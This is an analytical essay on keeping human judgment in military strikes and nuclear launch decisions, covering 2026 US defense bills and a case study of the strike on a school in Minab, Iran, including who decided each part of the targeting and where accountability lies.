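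Approving strikes one at a time can also hide the total expected civilian deaths. If, on one day, ten officers each approve a strike expected to kill two civilians, each may have judged reasonably, but nobody has decided whether 20 deaths a day are acceptable. A person must decide that in advance to set a daily or weekly limit, so case-by-case approval is safer with such a limit than without one.

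### Nuclear use

There is every reason to wait before using nuclear weapons, yet a leader might have to decide faster than for almost any other attack of comparable size. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and after detection, confirmation and a briefing, a US president might have ten minutes or less to decide. If lack of time were enough to justify automating a decision, nuclear retaliation would be an obvious candidate.

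In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States consider an automated nuclear response system, because faster enemy missiles might leave leaders too little time to respond. The Soviet Union had built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders, although most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to order the launch. Supporters of such systems think an enemy is less likely to attack if killing a country's leaders would not prevent retaliation.

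The case for automating nuclear retaliation is weaker than the case for automating rocket defense because retaliation does not stop the missiles already in flight. The United States also has missiles on submarines that are very hard to find, so it could respond hours later. It might lose some land-based missiles by waiting, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. That understanding of American strategy was not built into the warning system. This is only one case, and Petrov could not have ordered a launch, but it is good evidence that a few minutes of human thought can be worth having.

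In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Military officers verify that an order is authentic, but the law requires no one else's consent. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such decisions, but it set no penalty for violations.

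Britain, France and the United States jointly pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over the use of nuclear weapons. More surprisingly, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024. It was China's first such commitment with the United States. Neither government explained what counts as control or offered a way to check it, and Russia joined neither statement.

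The Lima wording covers "the decision to use" but not the software that informs it. A president with ten minutes and a computer's report that an attack is 98 percent certain would still formally decide, but the report would largely determine the choice. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command and control, and the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. So the nuclear powers have accepted the principle more readily than they have accepted outside scrutiny of how they apply it.

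In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a categorical ban on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Arms Control Today reported. Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Her proposal addresses the gap in the Lima wording more directly, since the choice of targets largely determines how many people would die. But computers have helped planners with nuclear targets for decades, so a ban would need a workable line between AI and older software. A ban could also rule out tools that catch errors.

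A human decision on nuclear use can be made too early. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him. People controlled that decision at every step, but they made it in advance, and the Lima statement would not clearly forbid a similar authorization. Presidents also choose from strike options that planners have already prepared. Keeping the decision individual therefore requires that the person deciding knows this particular attack is under way, and that somebody has recently reconsidered the options.

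### Decisions that govern many strikes

Some decisions should stay individual even though they aren't about a single target. Opening a campaign, widening an area, loosening a threshold and changing a target profile each determine what hundreds of later strikes may hit. Each is an advance authorization, so a person needs to judge it afresh on current facts.

Forces need a new decision whenever a change would let them attack something the existing authorization does not allow. The person deciding should have at least as much authority as whoever signed the original. Anyone in the chain of command may narrow an authorization at once, because narrowing it does not expose anyone to an attack that no one has judged.

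The case for requiring a fresh decision is strongest when opening a campaign, because the political purpose of the fighting determines what counts as a military gain in every later strike. The argument against is that a government attacked by surprise at night may have no time to deliberate, so it needs standing orders for self-defense. Those orders can be limited to the first response, so that going to war still requires a fresh decision.

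In the United States, an opening decision without limits was later used to justify a new war. In 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and those who harbored them. Later presidents relied on the same law to fight the Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. Defenders say the group grew out of al-Qaeda and that Congress kept funding the operations, but members of Congress never had to vote on whether the new war was worth fighting.

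A similar dispute continues over Iran. Senator Mark Kelly said one reason he opposed the 2026 defense bill was that President Trump had defied Congress in going to war there, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer. In November, how Congress should respond to possible renewed military action was still one of the most contested questions before it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Resuming a campaign after a pause should count as opening a new one, whoever has the power to decide, because the enemy's forces, the location of civilians and the prospects for a settlement will all have changed.

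Small extensions to a mission's area or hours add up, as small software updates do. With the invented figures used earlier, the commander's six-hour mission over 400 square kilometers has 0.10 expected wrongful attacks.

| Change to the radar mission | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original authorization | 0.10 |
| Eight hours instead of six | 0.12 |
| Also 600 km² instead of 400 | 0.18 |
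| Also a looser profile, with a 4% chance of a false match instead of 2% | 0.36 |

An officer asked to approve any one of these steps might consider it small, but together they more than triple the risk. Each request should therefore show the total change since the original authorization.

The objection is that combat moves too fast for paperwork, and a commander who receives 30 extension requests in a night will soon approve them by reflex. She can avoid most of these requests by including a small reserve in the original order, such as one extra hour if a reconnaissance crew has just confirmed that the area is still empty. Using the reserve would not widen the authorization, because she has already judged that case.

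**Loosening a civilian-harm threshold.** A commander who has a good reason to accept more risk, as she may if enemy tanks are about to break into a city, can approve that particular strike above the threshold and leave the rule alone. Changing the rule also permits strikes when there is no such need, by officers who never heard the reason for the change. The Israeli officers' accounts of a limit that rose and fell within weeks show how easily such a change can become routine. The Senate's 2026 defense bill includes a section on oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

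Engineers may need to adjust a target profile every week as the enemy retunes its radars, and requiring a commander's signature each time could leave the munitions useless. A change plan like those for medical devices is reasonable for small adjustments, but not for adding a new class of target. Extending a radar profile to include trucks puts civilian drivers at risk, so the old estimate of harm no longer applies, however well the new profile performs in trials.

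### The bills in Congress

The Senate committee's provisions on autonomous weapons are part of its National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit them to Kelly, who had introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the Senate on June 4. Arms Control Today attributes most of the text to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial portions to Kelly's bill.

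The committee text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Weapons would have to allow operator supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. The bill would also put the senior review into law. It would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

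A strict reading of the supervision requirement would rule out the munitions in the invented case, which fly for six hours without a radio link. On a looser reading, a timer that disables the warhead might count as a way to end an attack, and a commander who set it might count as supervising. The Pentagon would probably prefer the looser reading.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially banning lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban's strength would depend on how "appropriate" is interpreted. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer go further, writing that Kelly's amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain". That is true if deciding to deploy a weapon counts as taking part in the chain, as it does under the current directive. Nuclear launch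 is the only decision that the provisions, as reported, would clearly reserve for a person every time.

Definitions could also change which decisions must stay individual. Another 2026 bill, published on the US government's govinfo site, covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a homing missile might count as autonomous even if a gunner locked it on to a tank, since it engages the tank by itself.

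The House version is less specific. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The update would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating a use of force. This would help with advance authorization by making it harder for each person to assume that someone else had decided. To enforce the rule on widening, the procedures would also need to identify whoever changed an authorization after the first signature.

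Neither version settles what happens to waivers of the senior review. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address them, so it is unclear whether they would survive. A law already in force requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, and to state its reason and expected duration. The commentary recommends a further notice if a waiver runs longer than expected. This applies the rule on widening to the Pentagon itself, although telling Congress about an extension is a weaker check than having to justify it beforehand.

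None of the new provisions had become law by early December. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee had approved its version 18 to 9, and Kelly voted against it although it contained his provision. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion to proceed on July 27. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House.

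Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the negotiated package could appear within days. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for half a century, so some version will probably become law. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can know whether the autonomy provisions survived. If Congress does not finish by January 3, the bills expire and the work begins again under Democratic majorities. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate language, would then be in line to chair the committee that writes the next bill.

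## Checking afterwards who judged what

The House provision on identifying who authorized a use of force would give reviewers a name. A reviewer also needs to know what that person decided. She can find out by dividing the decision to strike into four components: what the target was, whether attacking it was lawful, how much civilian harm to expect, and whether to go ahead. For each component she records:

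- the person who decided it, by name or post ("the staff" or "the system" is not enough);
- when that person decided;
- what information the person had seen, which may be much less than the military held;
- what else the person could have chosen, such as refusing, waiting or asking for a new photograph.

If she finds no such person, or finds only someone who could not refuse, then nobody judged that component, even if many people signed the order.

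On the US view, an engineer or staff officer can make part of the judgment months before a strike, and the reviewer should accept that part if the relevant facts were still the same on the day. If the facts had changed and nobody reconsidered that part, the reviewer should leave its entry blank.

If a munition in the hypothetical case hits a radar beside an apartment building, the reviewer can list the commander as the person who judged the expected harm, noting that the commander's estimate covered the whole operation and did not assess this building separately.

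To check a whole program, a reviewer can trace a random sample of strikes, including ones that went well, since a good result may have been luck. If all four components have a full entry for each of 59 sampled strikes, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one strike in 20 across the program has an incomplete entry.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the southern town of Minab. Kevin Baker blamed this attack on outdated data in the Maven targeting software. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that US forces had hit the school, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed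 an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The figure of 175 dates from the first weeks, when a United Nations expert gave it as a minimum.

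Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as a single compound, and by 2016 a fence and a separate school entrance divided them, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch.

The Pentagon's main targeting database still listed the site as military. Much of the intelligence behind the first strikes was more than ten years old because analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, according to a CNN report summarized in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). One analyst had noticed the changes at the school by 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database.

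CNN's sources also said that alerts marked old records for a fresh check. Staff needed a senior officer's approval to put a flagged site on the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the story. Senior commanders gave that approval, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Central Command, which ran the attack, declined to comment, so this part of the story rests on anonymous sources.

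The attack did not involve an autonomous weapon. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a product of the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. Staff used it to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours, and the school site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

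It is hard to see why anyone would wait for Maven to flag old records if the targeting system already did. Perhaps the alerts appeared only when staff built the list, and people later in the process never saw them. Investigators would need to check this to determine who knew that the record was old.

The intended target is also in dispute. Early reports, such as KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, said the missiles were meant for a nearby Guard facility. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article by the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the UN mission's report, says the mission concluded that the school building itself was the intended point of impact. Both accounts could be right if planners mistook the school for one of the base's buildings. The mission also reported that the United States had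 relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active Guard missile base, according to the Turkish outlet Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate the deadly strike on an Iranian school, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past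 November midterms*. It does not seem to have been released by late November.

### Who decided what

| Component | Who decided, and when | What they had seen | What else they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target was | Unnamed analysts, apparently more than ten years earlier | Evidence from when the school was part of the base | Check again, as one analyst began to do by 2019 |
| Whether attacking it was lawful | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Ask for a recent image |
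| Civilian harm to expect | Nobody from the civilian-harm staff, and no one else publicly known | Not publicly known | Map the surroundings, or find a less dangerous way to strike |
| Whether to go ahead | Senior commanders, around the start of the war, by CNN's account | Alerts that the record was old | Recheck, postpone or drop the target |

Pentagon investigators can tell whether the gaps mean that nobody decided or only that nobody has published the name, but outsiders can't. Even if a lawyer approved the target, she may have seen only its classification. She could then have confirmed that a Guard facility is a lawful target, but not that this building was a Guard facility.

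The clearest gap concerns what the building was. Analysts may have classified the compound correctly years ago, but the site changed and nobody corrected the entry. According to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026), the school was on lists of "verified" targets, a label that would have encouraged people to defer to one another.

This was formally case-by-case approval, since people put one identified site through a multi-stage process, but they relied on a judgment made years earlier about a different use of the building.

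### Who could have caught the error

The entry would have been easiest to correct in 2019, when a link between two databases, or a phone call, might have been enough. The alerts offered a second chance. By CNN's account they worked as designed, and the commanders could have rechecked the site or left it off the list.

Civilian-harm specialists might also have caught it. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions, but someone mapping the civilians around the base would have had a fair chance of finding the school. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that archived copies of the school's website show it was next to the Guard compound.

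Software could also have helped. Targeting experts have suggested automatically checking target lists against public maps, NDTV reported. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. People would still have to decide what to do about an anomaly, and they reportedly approved the Minab strike despite an alert.

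Individual approval at the end would probably have helped only if the approver had looked at a recent satellite image, which might have shown the soccer pitch and the separate entrance.

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Assuming ten minutes per target, that check would take 167 hours for 1,000 targets, or a little over eight hours each for 20 analysts. Planners had a serious reason for speed, because they wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond. That reason is stronger for mobile launchers than for a building that would still be there the next day.

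A person watching live video might have prevented some of the deaths, depending on the time between the missiles. Early reports put the two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have been long enough to call off the second. The UN mission found only a brief interval, and a minute or two would not have been enough. The mission also found that the second missile hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

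### The Australian draft procedures

The article on The Cove about a commander with 90 seconds to decide includes five draft procedures, one of which is the second officer's approval. They are meant as examples for units to adapt, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished doctrine, but a reviewer can ask whether each would have filled an entry in the Minab table.

In a call-and-response procedure, the operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence, the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorizing the strike. The exchange establishes who decided, when, and part of what the commander knew. But the operator doesn't have to say how old the data are. At Minab the source was an official database, which would have sounded reassuring.

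The bias flag is a tag for recommendations whose data came from a partner or an unknown source, or whose model has recently changed. It triggers extra paperwork and a later review but does not stop the strike. According to CNN, the American safeguard was stricter, since a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval, but it still failed. A flag would be more effective if it removed the target from the list until someone had rechecked it.

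**The lawyer's script** has five questions. One is whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence independent of the AI. This is the article's best question for a case like Minab, where an honest lawyer would have had to answer that she had only an old record. But the article's scene allows 30 seconds, which would leave only six seconds per question. For any target that does not move, staff could answer most of the questions hours earlier.

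The after-action record lists the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any flags. It would preserve much of what a reviewer needs, though it should also state what alternatives the commander had and why she went ahead. It covers only strikes derived from AI, and officers could argue about whether that includes a strike based on an old database entry that passed through Maven.

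In the article's scene, the commander has to invent a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, but the commander still thinks about it for six months. The article attributes the good outcome to luck.

### Signs that early judgment was empty

Reviewers often won't have a failed strike to trace, but they can still look for signs that the people who approved a program weren't judging it.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
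|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain a threshold | Ask whoever signed it why the limit is 15 minutes and not five | The author has moved on and left the reasons in a file |
| Reviewers never refuse | Slip in a few files with known faults | Staff drop weak cases before the review |
| Commanders renew limits unchanged | Ask what they looked at before renewing | Nothing relevant had changed |
| Errors lead to no revision | Look for a changed rule, profile or procedure after each known error | The cause was unlikely to recur |

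A lack of refusals is weak evidence that a reviewer approves requests without judging them. If one request in 100 deserves refusal, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37 percent chance of approving 100 in a row, and about a 5 percent chance of approving 300. Planting files that should be refused is a much faster test. The stronger evidence in the accounts of Lavender is that officers checked only whether the target was a man, so they had no grounds for refusing any man on the list.

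Since Minab, Palantir has changed its software, Central Command has refilled a handful of the posts it had cut, and the April targeting doctrine has included new material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff describes that doctrine as the product of several years' work, so the strike may have had little influence on it. None of the reported changes concerns the rule that let commanders approve a site despite an alert.

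### Legal responsibility

Someone can still be responsible for a component that nobody judged. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a commander who leaves that question unanswered may break the law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It found that the United States had directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission's standard of proof was reasonable grounds to believe, which is lower than a criminal court's, and it did not convict anyone.

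If CNN's account is right, the alerts are strong evidence of that awareness. This creates a bad incentive, because a commander whose software gave no alerts would be harder to prosecute. Command responsibility, set out in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, closes part of the gap. Superiors can be responsible for subordinates' violations if they had information that should have alerted them and did not do what they could to prevent the violations. The rule does not cover a commander who never received information such as the analyst's note from 2019. The revised US doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

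Developers seldom decide any part of a particular strike, so their liability depends more on what they knew and what they told the military. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a military contractor is generally protected from lawsuits over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users often come to expect more than the contracts promise. A developer who learns that officers are relying on a check the software does not perform should warn them in writing, and a reviewer should look for that warning.

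A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This matters at Minab because officials described the cause as an accumulation of smaller decisions, and perhaps no one person was reckless enough to convict. That responsibility is hard to enforce. Iran is pursuing legal action in the United States and four European countries, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a Vietnamese report from November. But courts generally treat foreign states as immune from suits over their armed forces' conduct in war, and US law bars most damages claims against the US government that arise from combat.

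The UN human rights chief said that those who carried out the attack have a duty to investigate it promptly and transparently, according to The Standard's *UN demands justice after Iran school strike*. The Pentagon's report may be the only document that can show who decided each component. The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when it is complete.
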